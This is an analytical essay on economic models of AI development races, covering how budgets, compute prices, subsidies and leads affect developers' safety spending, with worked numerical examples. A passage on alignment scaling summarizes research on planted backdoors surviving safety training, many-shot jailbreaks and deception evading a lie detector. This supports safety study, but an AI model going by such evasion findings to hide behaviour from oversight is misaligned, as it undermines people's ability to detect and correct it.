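Let the odds of survival be s/x, the case θ = 1. The survival probability is then s/(s + x), which is simply the safety share, and if someone is certain to win, the size of the budget has no effect. Now bring back failure as a rival with 2 units in capability. If failure "wins", AGI does not arrive and every developer gets 0. Write y for a developer's capability share, which is also the probability that its system causes a catastrophe. Its payoff is

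uᵢ = [yᵢ(V(1 − yᵢ) − Dyᵢ) − D·Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼ²] / (2/B + Σⱼ yⱼ).

The budget appears only in the term 2/B, which measures how serious the prospect of failure is. With d = D/V, setting the slope to zero for n identical developers gives

(2n − 1 + nd)y² − (n − 1 − 4(1 + d)/B)y − 2/B = 0.

The table uses V = 100 and D = 200.

| Budget of each | AGI arrives, two developers | Catastrophe if it arrives, two developers | AGI arrives, five developers | Catastrophe if it arrives, five developers |
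|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 16.5% | 31% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 61% | 15.5% | 83% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 94% | 14.5% | 98% | 20.9% |

Larger budgets always make arrival more likely. They make the system that arrives safer when there are two developers and more dangerous when there are five. The dividing line is n = 2 + V/D, here 2.5, and it is also the number of developers at which the expected payoff from AGI arriving is exactly zero. (That payoff is V(1 − y)/n − Dy. Setting it to zero and substituting into the equation above gives the same n at every budget.)

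The effect of a larger budget on safety depends on whether developers expect to gain or lose from AGI's arrival. With two developers, each expects to gain. When budgets are small, they give up some safety to make arrival likelier. As budgets grow, arrival becomes nearly certain without that sacrifice, so they can be more careful. With five developers, each expects to lose. When budgets are small, they have a reason to hold back on speed, since AGI might then never arrive. Large budgets remove that possibility, so developers have less reason to hold back.

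So the dependence of arrival on speed can produce the change of sign, but it isn't enough by itself. If the variant uses the original formula σ = s/(1 + s), five developers become safer as their budgets go from 10 to 100, with survival rising from 81 to 94 percent, even though AGI has a negative expected payoff for them at the lower budget. The direct benefit of more safety spending outweighs the change in incentives. The sign changes cleanly in the table because α equals θβ there, which removes that direct benefit.

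For two developers, larger budgets lower the chance of a catastrophe given that AGI arrives, but they also make its arrival much more likely. The overall chance of a catastrophe therefore rises with budget, from 2.3 percent to 9.5 percent and then to 13.6 percent. If failure to build AGI only means delay, and AGI comes eventually in any case, the conditional chance is the relevant one. If that failure can be permanent, giving two careful developers more compute still raises total risk.

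### What follows for policy

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments. That qualification matters most for limits on compute, because restricting each firm's resources makes conditional risk worse when the market is below the critical size. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and capability.

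According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the case for a public project is that it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more cautious. The running example supports only the first claim. With the usual stakes and the original survival formula, adding a public developer that spends 8 of its 10 units on safety lowers the overall chance of a catastrophe from 16.7 to 16.2 percent, because the public developer sometimes wins and is less likely to cause a disaster when it does. But the two private developers reduce their safety spending slightly, from 5 units to 4.8, because they face an extra rival whose caution doesn't fully offset the added competition. Whether private firms respond with more care seems to depend on features that the example lacks, such as an effect of speed on when AGI arrives.

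### Splitting a fixed pool

We can test the claim about fragmentation directly by dividing an industry's 20 units first between two developers and then among five. We again assume D = 0 and a certain winner.

| Survival formula | Total capability spending, two developers | Total capability spending, five developers | Survival, two developers | Survival, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = s/20 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 33% | 11% |
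| σ = s/(1 + s) | 13.6 | 13.1 | 76% | 58% |
| odds = s/x² | 3.2 | 5.9 | 77% | 67% |

Survival falls in every row. Total capability spending, the counterpart of total speed, rises in the first and third rows and falls slightly in the second. The published result that fragmentation raises conditional risk therefore holds for all three survival formulas, but the result that it shifts the pool towards speed holds for only two of them.

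The second row differs because splitting a pool both adds rivals and shrinks each budget. Going from two developers to five while leaving each with 10 units cuts the safety share from 32 to 26 percent. Shrinking those five budgets from 10 units to 4 then raises the share to 34 percent, because safety work still has high returns for small developers. The second effect is slightly stronger, so the industry's total safety spending rises from 6.4 units to 6.9 after the split. Under σ = s/20, the share does not depend on the budget, so only the added rivalry has an effect, and total capability spending rises.

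In this example, the industry spends more on safety but ends up less safe because only the winner's own safety work protects anyone. Five developers who each spend 1.4 units on safety mostly repeat the same early work, and none of them has the protection that 3.2 units would provide. This loss would be smaller if developers shared their safety findings freely, although each would then be tempted to leave the work to the others.

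When danger grows with capability, splitting the pool among very many developers can help. In the third row, dividing it among 100 developers with 0.2 units each brings survival back to 77 percent, because all of their systems are weak. That result depends on the assumption that someone always wins, no matter how little anyone spends.

### When more competitors mean more care

Polborn, one of the authors of the 2026 paper, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in his own paper a year earlier, where two is usually the most dangerous number. His numerical example gives the sizes. In it the probability of a catastrophe in the least reckless equilibrium is

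[1 + (N²/(N − 1)) · (1 + π/N)/(απ)]⁻¹,

where N is the number of players, π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α is now the decisiveness of the contest (a different use of the letter from the one above). With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the probability is 6.7 percent for two players, 6.1 for three and 4.5 for five. In a far more decisive contest, with α = 30, it is 42 percent for two and 32 for five.

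In that model, a new player brings its own technology and takes no chips or staff from the incumbents, so the duplication that hurts five small developers never arises. Polborn also considers adding a direct cost to developing a stronger technology. This leaves most of his results qualitatively intact, though it weakens the finding that a sufficiently decisive contest always produces total recklessness. But the cost is an investment, and investing more doesn't leave a player with less for safety.

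The other difference is that any player in Polborn's model can cause the disaster, not only the winner. The two papers can be reconciled by splitting the pool of 20 in the version of the running example where each developer carries its own independent risk, with V = 100 and D = 200. Five developers each put 77 percent of their small budgets into safety, compared with 59 percent for two developers with larger budgets, so each is more careful, as Polborn would predict. But the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe falls from 73 percent with two developers to 25 percent with five. Much of the apparent disagreement about competition arises because one paper measures each developer's care and the other measures the risk to everyone.

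### Why richer societies buy safety and racing developers may not

Growth economists have a more optimistic account of what happens as resources expand. They usually study a planner who chooses for a whole society. Gan summarises two of these models. In Jones (2016), researchers can look for ways to raise living standards or prevent deaths. In Aschenbrenner (2020), scientists either add to consumption or build up safety technology. In both, if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, the planner shifts resources towards safety as society grows richer, because people then gain less from additional goods and have more to lose by dying.

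The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, describes an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger rises while society adopts risky technologies and falls once it is rich enough to put safety ahead of further growth. The name comes from the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop.

A planner divides a budget B between consumption c and safety s, and a society that survives enjoys welfare of 1 − e^(−c), which rises quickly and then levels off. Under the original survival formula, welfare multiplied by the probability of survival is highest when e^c = 1 + s + s². The planner's safety share therefore rises with the budget, from 47 percent when B is 1 to 62 percent when it is 10 and 91 percent when it is 100. Two racing developers with the same budgets and survival formula chose smaller shares as their budgets grew, falling from 56 to 32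 to 13 percent.

Racing developers keep wanting a lead however much capability they have, whereas the planner eventually stops wanting more consumption. When two developers both have ten times as much capability, one that adds one percent more still raises its chance of winning by half a percent. The two divide their budgets as a lone planner would if welfare were the square root of consumption, which grows without limit. With n developers the exponent is (n − 1)/n, so a race with more developers resembles a planner for whom extra consumption loses value more slowly.

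The growth models also contain an argument for speed, but it is weaker in a race. Gan reports that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show faster technological development lowering cumulative risk when stagnation is itself unsafe. Faster, Please! explains that if safe development takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 leaves less time exposed to danger. Gan's takeoff model gives the same result in one special case. If the only danger is a constant monthly risk from running existing systems, and safety learning proceeds at a steady rate, slowing down adds exposure and raises cumulative hazard. In his baseline, however, half of the hazard at full speed comes from training stronger systems. Going faster doesn't avoid that hazard, while slower progress gives safety knowledge time to accumulate before those systems are trained. In a fixed-budget race, going faster also takes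 resources from the work that would make each step safe.

In Gan's model of a single regulated lab, safety work should usually be heaviest early, relative to the compute that serves customers, so even a planner need not wait to become rich before prioritizing safety. Gan gives three reasons why this differs from the growth models: his regulator values customer services equally at every date, the danger ends when the takeoff does, and safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. The growth models describe societies over long periods, where all three assumptions may be false, so both results can be right for their own settings. A developer in a race of a year or two is closer to Gan's setting.

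A few studies try to add rivals to the growth models. Currie's bachelor's thesis, *ai risk in race*, extends Jones's later work on AI by comparing a benevolent planner with competitors who gain more from reaching AGI first than second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws on Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to see the future they would be saving for, so they invest less in reducing the risk.

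Wealth could still make racing developers more careful if it led them to see a catastrophe as worse relative to the prize, but the effect would have to be large. In the running example, when budgets rise from 10 to 100, the safety share stays at 32 percent only if the catastrophe loss D grows from zero to almost seven times V.

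## How the prices of safety and capability change the split

A developer with a fixed money budget responds differently when chip prices change for every use than when a discovery makes only safety work cheaper.

If all compute becomes more expensive, the effect is the same as a smaller budget, because the same money buys less compute. When the price doubles, 10 units of money buy only 5 of compute. Two developers in the running example (with D = 0) then raise their safety share from 32 to 40 percent, but survival falls from 76 to 67 percent. If danger grows with the square of capability (θ = 2), survival rises slightly, from 77 to 78 percent. So the rule for budget size also determines whether more expensive compute helps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would add that the answer also depends on the number of firms.

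### When safety becomes cheaper

Suppose a unit of safety costs c and a unit of capability still costs 1, so that x + c·s = B. Moving one unit of money out of safety now gives up 1/c units of it, and the condition for the best split becomes

(n − 1)/(n x) = σ′(s)/(c·σ(s)).

With two developers, budgets of 10 and c = 1/2, this gives s(1 + s) = 4(10 − s/2), so s = 5. Each developer now spends 2.5 on 5 units of safety, whereas at full price it spent 3.22 on 3.22 units. The safety share of spending falls from 32 to 25 percent, survival rises from 76 to 83 percent, and capability spending rises from 6.78 to 7.5. If the developers had kept spending 3.22 on safety, survival would have reached 87 percent, so they lose about a third of the possible gain in survival by moving money to capability.

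Economists split a response like this into two parts. The substitution effect is the shift towards whatever has become relatively cheap. The income effect comes from the money the lower price frees, which the buyer can spend on anything. Halving the price of safety frees 1.61 units of money if a developer keeps buying its old 3.22 units of safety. If both developers lost that 1.61, each would buy 4.48 units of safety and cut capability from 6.78 to 6.15. These changes are the substitution effect. Returning the money adds the income effect, which raises safety to 5 and capability to 7.5. The income effect on capability is about twice the size of the substitution effect, so capability ends up higher than before.

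With the power form of survival, where σ is proportional to sᵃ, the two effects on capability cancel exactly. If a = 1/2, two developers each spend 5 on safety and 5 on capability, whatever the price of safety. When that price halves, the same safety work costs each developer 2.5 less. If they lost that 2.5 from their budgets, they would cut capability spending from 5 to 3.75. Because they keep it, capability spending stays at 5, and the 5 they spend on safety buys twice as much work.

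The results differ because, under the power form, one percent more safety always raises survival by the same percentage. Under σ = s/(1 + s), if a developer kept spending 3.22 at the lower price, one percent more safety would raise survival by only 0.13 percent, compared with 0.24 percent before. The developer therefore moves money to capability. It would spend more on safety after a price cut only if each extra percent of safety work raised survival by a larger percentage as the amount of work increased. That can't continue for long, because survival cannot exceed 1.

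The catastrophe loss raises the share of spending that goes to safety, but that share still falls when safety gets cheaper. At V = 100 and D = 200, halving the cost of safety lowers each developer's safety share from 50 to 40 percent. The probability of survival rises from 83 to 89 percent, and each developer's payoff rises from 8.3 to 22.2.

### When capability becomes cheaper

If the price of capability halves for every developer, each unit of money buys twice as much capability. The odds of winning depend only on the ratio of a developer's capability to its rivals', so the same spending gives the same odds. The proportional gain in win probability from one more unit of money is still (1 − q)/x, where x is the money spent on capability. If danger does not depend on capability, the rest of the condition is also unchanged, so the developers keep the same split, build systems twice as capable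 and face the same risk.

If danger does depend on capability, the same spending now produces more dangerous systems. The table gives the results for two developers with budgets of 10 and D = 0, with shares measured in money.

| Prices | Safety share, θ = 0 | Survival, θ = 0 | Safety share, θ = 1 | Survival, θ = 1 | Safety share, θ = 2 | Survival, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 76.3% | 67% | 66.7% | 84% | 77.1% |
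| Safety at half price | 25% | 83.3% | 56% | 71.9% | 79% | 78.0% |
| Capability at half price | 32% | 76.3% | 76% | 61.8% | 92% | 76.1% |
| Both at half price | 25% | 83.3% | 67% | 66.7% | 88% | 76.5% |

The last row is the same as doubling the budget. A change in the price of compute moves both prices in the same direction. When compute gets cheaper, the net effect on safety is the benefit of cheaper safety minus the harm of cheaper capability. At θ = 0 cheaper capability does no harm, at θ = 1 the harm cancels the benefit, and at θ = 2 the harm is larger.

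Cheaper safety raises survival in every column, but at θ = 2 the gain is less than one percentage point. Survival would have risen to 87 percent if the developers had kept the same split, but they spend a third more on capability, which makes their systems harder to protect. This is one answer to a puzzle that Modeling Cooperation poses in announcing its web app and that the Centre for the Governance of AI repeats on its page for the tool, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In the puzzle, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

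### The model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager

The fullest study of prices in an AI race is the one by Jensen and colleagues, whose developers buy compute at a price and choose how much of it to use. Two production functions turn compute into results. Performance is

P = G·x^β,

and the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster are

O = A·s^α·P^(−θ).

A and G measure productivity (G is the paper's B, renamed to avoid confusion with the budget), and α, β and θ have the same meanings as in the budget-size rule. θ can also be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars if nobody will buy an unsafe one.

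Shares of total performance decide the odds of winning. The winner's prize is 1, a disaster costs each player d, and compute costs r per unit. In the base case, where every player carries its own risk, the chance of a safe outcome, σ, is the product of all the terms O/(1 + O), and each player's payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + s).

In the alternative case only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the running example.

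Jensen and colleagues wrote a program to find the equilibria. It starts with a strategy for each player, then repeatedly replaces each strategy with the best reply to the other players' strategies from the previous round. If the strategies stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium. The procedure may not converge, but they report that it works well in practice.

The paper's four claims rest on this program. For each claim, the researchers picked a finite set of parameter values, solved for the equilibrium at each, and accepted the claim if it held at all of them. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior", not strict mathematical results. Developers in this model also choose their total spending, so a developer that receives a discount may save some of the money.

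In a blog post, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, Jensen varies one productivity at a time for two identical players with d = 0. Raising A, which makes safety cheaper, increases both safety and performance. Raising the productivity of performance increases performance and leaves safety unchanged, provided θ is 0. Both results match the fixed-budget example, but performance rises with A for a different reason. When d = 0, θ = 0 and β = 1, setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives x = σ/(4r). Developers buy more capability because the prize is more likely to survive and is therefore worth more to pursue, even if cheaper safety frees no money.

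Jensen explains the second result by arguing that both players benefit when either one spends on safety. If performance became cheaper for both and one put the saving into safety, the other would benefit just as much and could use its own saving to pull ahead.

### One price for everyone

Under Claim 1, when players are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. In the paper's example, α = β = 0.5, so both kinds of output grow with the square root of compute and the threshold is θ = 1. This condition is the same as the budget-size rule, since θ > α/β means that θβ is larger than α.

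The paper's introduction gets the condition backwards. It says that safety increases with price when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending, which would mean α > θβ. Claim 1, its derivation, the abstract and the last sentence of the same paragraph of the introduction all say the opposite. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, also correctly states that cheaper compute improves safety only if safety can outpace performance as spending grows.

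An argument supports Claim 1 in addition to the numerical tests. A developer that buys compute at price r keeps buying until another unit is worth r in both safety and capability. The two uses are then equally valuable at the margin, which is also the condition for dividing a fixed budget. The price therefore affects the split only through the total that developers buy, and for any given total the survival probability is the same as in the fixed-budget model. If identical developers buy less compute when its price rises, Claim 1 follows from the rule for smaller budgets. The argument holds for both ways of aggregating risk and for any d, since these only rescale one side of the condition.

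### A discount for one developer

When only one developer gets cheaper compute, the effect on safety depends on the size of the discount. According to Claim 2, if d is above zero, a large enough discount for a single player can bring the probability of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 1. In the paper's illustration, player 1's price stays at 1 while player 2's price falls. Unless θ is low, the probability of a safe outcome falls at first, and it approaches 1 only as player 2's price approaches zero.

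A small compute discount for one developer lets it make more capable systems, which are harder to protect if θ is high. Its rival falls behind and tries to catch up by moving compute out of safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* warns that safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a small advantage, because the rival still has a realistic chance of winning. With a very large discount, the rival cannot compete however much safety it gives up, so it has little reason to keep cutting safety. The leader, almost certain to win and with compute nearly free, can spend heavily on safety.

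A version of the running example shows both effects. Let θ = 2, V = 100 and D = 5, and suppose either developer can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins. With 10 units of compute each, there is a 62.6 percent chance that neither does. Doubling one developer's compute raises its own chance of not causing a catastrophe from 79 to 81 percent but lowers its rival's from 79 to 77 percent, and the chance that neither causes one falls to 62.3 percent. With a hundred times its original compute, the first developer's chance is 92 percent and its rival's is 71 percent, but the chance that neither causes a catastrophe rises to 65.6 percent.

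These movements are small because both developers keep rebalancing. The gain would also grow slowly in practice, since a subsidy that multiplies one firm's compute by a hundred adds three percentage points.

This requires d to be positive. If D = 0, the laggard loses nothing in a catastrophe except a prize it is unlikely to win. As the favoured developer's compute grows without limit, the laggard settles on spending 24 percent of its budget on capability, up from 16 percent, and the joint chance of safety falls from 60 to 57 percent. But with V = 100 and D = 200, just doubling the favoured developer's compute raises the joint chance of safety slightly, from 90.6 to 90.8 percent.

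Claim 2 can't be as general as its wording suggests. If losers can cause disasters and danger does not depend on performance (θ = 0), a laggard that gives up the race can still cause a catastrophe. A developer that puts all 10 of its units into safety has a one in 11 chance of causing one, however rich its rival is. In the model with purchased compute, the laggard stops buying safety once a further unit is not worth its price, so its risk stays above zero too. Testing at finitely many points can miss exceptions like this. Jensen and colleagues note another exception, which arises because the claim assumes a prize of fixed size. If developers value performance for its own sake, the leader may never stop pushing for more of it.

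### Helping the leader or the laggard

Most real subsidies are modest, so it matters who gets them. Claim 3 covers the case where one player is better at turning compute into performance. In the paper's example, that player is twice as productive as its competitor, and whichever player receives the subsidy pays half the other's price for compute.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive player is better than subsidizing the other if and only if θ > −1. This condition holds whenever safety gets harder as systems improve, and in some cases where it gets a little easier. If each player poses its own risk of disaster, subsidizing the more productive player is worse when θ is low and better when θ is high enough.

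Jensen and colleagues explain the reversal through the gap between the players. At low θ, both are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap pushes the weaker player to cut corners. At high θ, both are reluctant to invest, and the leader becomes more careful when its lead relieves some of the pressure. Subsidizing the weaker player does less good at high θ because it still has strong reasons to cut corners.

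"Better" means better than giving the same subsidy to the other player. In the example, when θ is high but not too high, subsidizing only the more productive player is the best option. At still higher values, it remains better than the other subsidies, but giving no subsidy is better still. This agrees with Claim 1, since cheap compute is itself a danger when θ is high.

### Helping the cautious developer

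Claim 4 supports subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer only when the developers' beliefs differ greatly. A safety-conscious player here is one that thinks A is low, so that safety takes a lot of work. In the paper's example, only the winner can cause a disaster. Player 1 correctly believes that A is 10, player 2 believes it is higher, and each knows what the other believes. Subsidizing player 1 is always better if player 2's belief is far enough from the truth, but subsidizing player 2 may be better if player 2 is only moderately overconfident. If every player can cause a disaster, the result no longer holds even for extreme differences in belief.

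An appendix defines caution by the cost of a disaster, d, which is twice as high for the more worried player. In one example with independent risks, the intuitive policy of subsidizing the more worried player gives lower safety than subsidizing the less worried one at every θ tested. If safety is made ten times as productive and performance half as productive, the more worried player becomes the better one to subsidize at high θ. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the less worried player is better only at modestly high θ under the original parameter values.

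A player with little fear of disaster makes deep cuts in safety when a subsidy puts its rival ahead, while a worried player makes smaller cuts. Giving the subsidy to the less worried player removes its reason for cutting, and the worried player can be trusted to stay fairly careful without help.

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an earlier post in Jensen's series, reports the same pattern for price increases. With α = β = 0.5 and θ at either 0.5 or 1.5, charging the worried player more gives a safer outcome than charging its rival more. (For θ = 0.5, the post says that α < θβ, but α is 0.5 and θβ is 0.25, which is why safety falls there as prices rise.) The pattern mostly holds when the players differ in productivity, but if the worried player is also better at producing performance, it should pay less when θ is in a middle range.

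I would not base a policy of taxing careful firms on this result, and neither does Jensen. He isn't sure what drives it, but he suspects the assumption that players can cause a disaster without winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team that can't win gives up and does no harm. The narrower, useful lesson is that a subsidy can affect the developer that doesn't get it more than the one that does.

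### Making the discount depend on safety

All these subsidies lower the price of compute for any use. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that merely changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts tied to behaviour, such as passing a safety audit, are probably much better. A discount on safety work alone lowers its price relative to capability work. In the symmetric fixed-budget example, such a discount always raises survival, whereas cheaper compute can lower it.

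ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group) applies this idea to tax policy in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). It argues that commercial pressure leads companies to put rapid development ahead of safety and security research. A credit that refunded half of safety spending would have the same effect as c = 1/2 in the running example. Developers would do 55 percent more safety work while spending less of their own money on it. Total safety spending per developer, including the refund, would rise from 3.22 to 5, at a public cost of 2.5.

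A tax could cover that cost. The economist Charles Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, could fund safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026). Suppose the tax fell only on chips used for capability. At θ = 0, a tax that all developers pay at the same rate doesn't change how they split their money, for the same reason that cheaper capability doesn't. Each developer would still spend 7.5 on capability, with 2.5 going to tax and 5 to compute. The tax would exactly fund the credit. Each developer would have 5 units of compute for safety and 5 for capability, survival would be 83 percent, and neither developer would fall behind the other. If danger grows with capability, the tax would also help directly by making capability more expensive.

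The benefit of taxing only capability compute depends on whether an authority can tell it apart from safety compute and whether the tax reaches every serious competitor. A tax on all GPUs avoids the first problem, but it also makes safety compute more expensive, so its benefit depends on how well the revenue is spent.

### How safety work scales with compute

Whether cheaper compute is good news depends on α, β and θ, and Jensen and colleagues had little evidence for them. They could cite a large literature showing that performance improves as a power law in compute, but for safety they relied on two Anthropic papers, from 2021 and 2022, that found power laws on some safety benchmarks. They also cite the later paper for the finding that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly. That paper compared how the models scale with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside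 a model, rather than with compute.

The preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures something closer to what the theory requires. For each type of failure, it measures how much effort a given method takes to bring a model up to a fixed safety target, and how that effort grows with model size N. If effort grows as a power of N and the available budget grows in proportion to N, safety takes a shrinking share of the budget when the exponent is below 1 and a growing share when it is above 1.

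The exponent corresponds to θβ/α in the race model, where safety compute must grow as x^(θβ/α) to keep the odds of survival fixed as capability compute x grows. This exponent is above 1 exactly when Claim 1's condition, θ > α/β, holds. So if N stands in for capability compute, Canale's dividing line also determines whether cheap compute helps or harms.

The results so far are mostly below it:

| Failure and models | Exponent for the effort needed |
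|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks on Pythia text classifiers | 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) |
| False answers, Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 |
| Risky stated dispositions, same models | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), same models | 0.89, or 0.83 with more runs; undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, same models | undetermined |

For the classifiers, Canale reanalysed public data on the compute needed to bring an attacker's success rate under 10 percent. He also ran the same training recipe on every size of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The results for false answers and dispositions also held for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, although the dispositions result depended on the smallest model.

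If these exponents are accurate, cheaper compute makes identical racers safer when the faults are known and narrow. The exponent below which this holds may be higher than 1. Compute-optimal training increases parameters and data together, so training compute grows roughly with the square of N, and safety compute would have to grow faster than that to take up a larger share.

There are several reasons not to rely on this. The slopes for false answers and dispositions rise towards 1 among the larger models. Canale proves that when effort is the sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so estimates from small models are too low. Suppose two risks take equal effort today, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. The combined exponent is 0.85, but it rises to 1.17 once models are a hundred times larger, even though neither risk's own exponent has changed. A developer that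 extrapolated from 0.85 would plan for safety's share of the budget to fall when it would need to rise.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In the backdoor experiment, between 128 and 256 training examples removed the backdoor when the trigger was known, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes when the trigger was unknown. The production function in the race model assumes that more compute always produces more safety, at a rate set by α. But for failures that nobody has found, the missing input may be knowledge of where to look, which lower compute prices help provide only indirectly.

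Older findings collected in the same preprint are mixed on whether safety gets harder as models grow. A "many-shot" jailbreak needs fewer examples in the prompt to work on larger models, which are also more susceptible to poisoned training data. But models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and in one family of Llama models the share of deception that escaped a lie detector fell from 34 to 14 percent as size increased. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured the effort needed to reach a fixed target, and makes no claim about frontier models.

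Models of the takeoff don't fill the gap either, since Gan assumes the rate at which research speeds up with compute. I think the evidence weakly favours α > θβ for faults developers already know how to train away, but that we can infer very little from it about loss of control, the risk the race models were built to study.

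## Slack, leads and a third use for the budget

Safety work does not reduce a developer's chance of winning the race if it uses resources that would not have helped the developer win. The word "slack" can describe several situations in which this is at least partly true. A developer may own more chips than its capability teams can use, have a comfortable lead over its rivals, or be able to move some compute from serving customers to safety without slowing its research. The opportunity cost of safety is different in each case.

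### Resources that capability work cannot absorb

Suppose that each of the two developers in the running example can use at most 5 of its 10 units for capability, perhaps because it has too few experienced researchers to run more experiments, or because its chips suit running models better than training them. With no catastrophe loss (D = 0), each developer would put 6.78 units into capability if it could. Under the limit, each puts 5 units into capability and the other 5 into safety. The odds of winning stay even, and the chance of survival rises from 76 to 83 percent.

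The developer can put only those 5 units into safety without taking any from capability. A sixth would lower its chance of winning from 50 to 44.4 percent, so a developer in this position spends only its slack on safety. If its budget doubled to 20 while the limit stayed at 5, all the new units would go to safety and survival would reach 94 percent, compared with 83 percent if capability could absorb more. At the higher stakes used earlier (V = 100 and D = 200), the limit would change nothing for developers with 10 units, because they already choose to spend 5 on capability and 5 on safety.

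The limit raises each developer's chance of winning safely from 38.1 to 41.7 percent, because it has the same effect as an agreement to restrain capability spending. If only one developer is limited, its rival raises safety spending slightly, from 3.22 to 3.43 units, and overall survival rises to 80 percent. But the limited developer's own chance of winning safely falls to 36 percent.

These results assume that safety work can use what capability work cannot. If both are short of the same researchers, spare chips won't help either of them. The results also assume that the developer has no other use for the spare units. If it could rent them out or use them to serve customers, safety would again have an opportunity cost, but in lost revenue rather than a lower chance of winning.

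### What a lead does

A developer with a larger budget than its rival has no idle units, since every extra unit of capability would still improve its odds of winning. The larger budget changes how much those better odds are worth relative to safety. The table shows two developers with D = 0 and weights survival by each developer's chance of winning.

| Budgets | Richer developer's safety spending | Its safety share | Poorer developer's safety spending | Richer developer's chance of winning | Survival |
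|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3.22 | 32% | 3.22 | 50% | 76% |
| 15 and 15 | 4.18 | 28% | 4.18 | 50% | 81% |
| 20 and 20 | 5.00 | 25% | 5.00 | 50% | 83% |
| 20 and 10 | 5.96 | 30% | 2.83 | 66% | 82% |
| 100 and 10 | 27.3 | 27% | 2.43 | 91% | 94% |

A developer with a budget of 20 units spends 25 percent of it on safety when its rival has the same budget and 30 percent when its rival has 10 units. The poorer developer cuts its safety spending from 3.22 units to 2.83 when its rival's budget doubles.

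Safety spending benefits a developer only if it wins. If the poorer developer keeps its old split while its rival's capability spending rises from 6.78 to 14.04 units, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 33 percent. Moving a unit from capability to safety would now lower that chance by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0 before, but that is about a tenth of its chance of winning, up from 8 percent. The extra unit of safety would improve survival by the same amount as before, so the developer has a stronger reason to cut safety. For the richer developer, moving a unit to safety would remove a smaller fraction of a larger chance of winning, and it has more to lose from a catastrophe.

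The poorer developer never cuts its safety spending below 2.32 units, however rich its rival becomes. It would spend the same amount in a race with very many developers, where its chance of winning would likewise be close to zero. Fear of catastrophe also weakens the effect. With V = 100 and D = 200, a developer with 10 units cuts its safety spending only from 5 to 4.8 when its rival's budget doubles, because losing to a safer rival is not so bad.

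Whether unequal budgets are better overall depends on who can cause the catastrophe. If only the winner can, dividing 30 units into 20 and 10 gives a survival probability of 82 percent, compared with 81 percent for an equal division, because the more careful developer usually wins. If either developer can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, the chance that neither does is 63 percent with the unequal division and 65 percent with the equal one.

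A head start works like a larger budget. If a developer with 10 units has already completed capability work worth another 10, and still wants more capability, it behaves as if it had 20 units. This makes the running example easier to compare with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams start with different capabilities and the highest score wins.

In that model, suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level L. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below L − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just below L − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)L, where e is its enmity towards the leader. It prefers to lose as long as L is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 when e = 1 and 0.6 when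 e = 0.5.

A small lead therefore allows very little caution. If two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average lead and the chance of avoiding a disaster are both one third. That chance rises to one half when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams are again more careful.

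### Leads in time, and leads that rivals cannot see

People discussing AI policy usually measure a lead in months. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capabilities. It also estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American progress stopped, because much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and methods. It describes this lead as "breathing room" that the United States could use to slow down and reduce risk.

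Unlike a larger budget, a lead in time shrinks as the leader uses it. If the leader spends six months on safety while its rival keeps going, its lead shrinks by six months. The AI Futures Project adds that racing may not preserve the lead either. If rivals can steal the leader's models, a leader that slows capability work while improving its security could end up further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

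Even if having a lead would encourage safety, the prospect of gaining one can undermine it by tempting a developer to abandon restraint. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to generate both profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm that secretly speeds up build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

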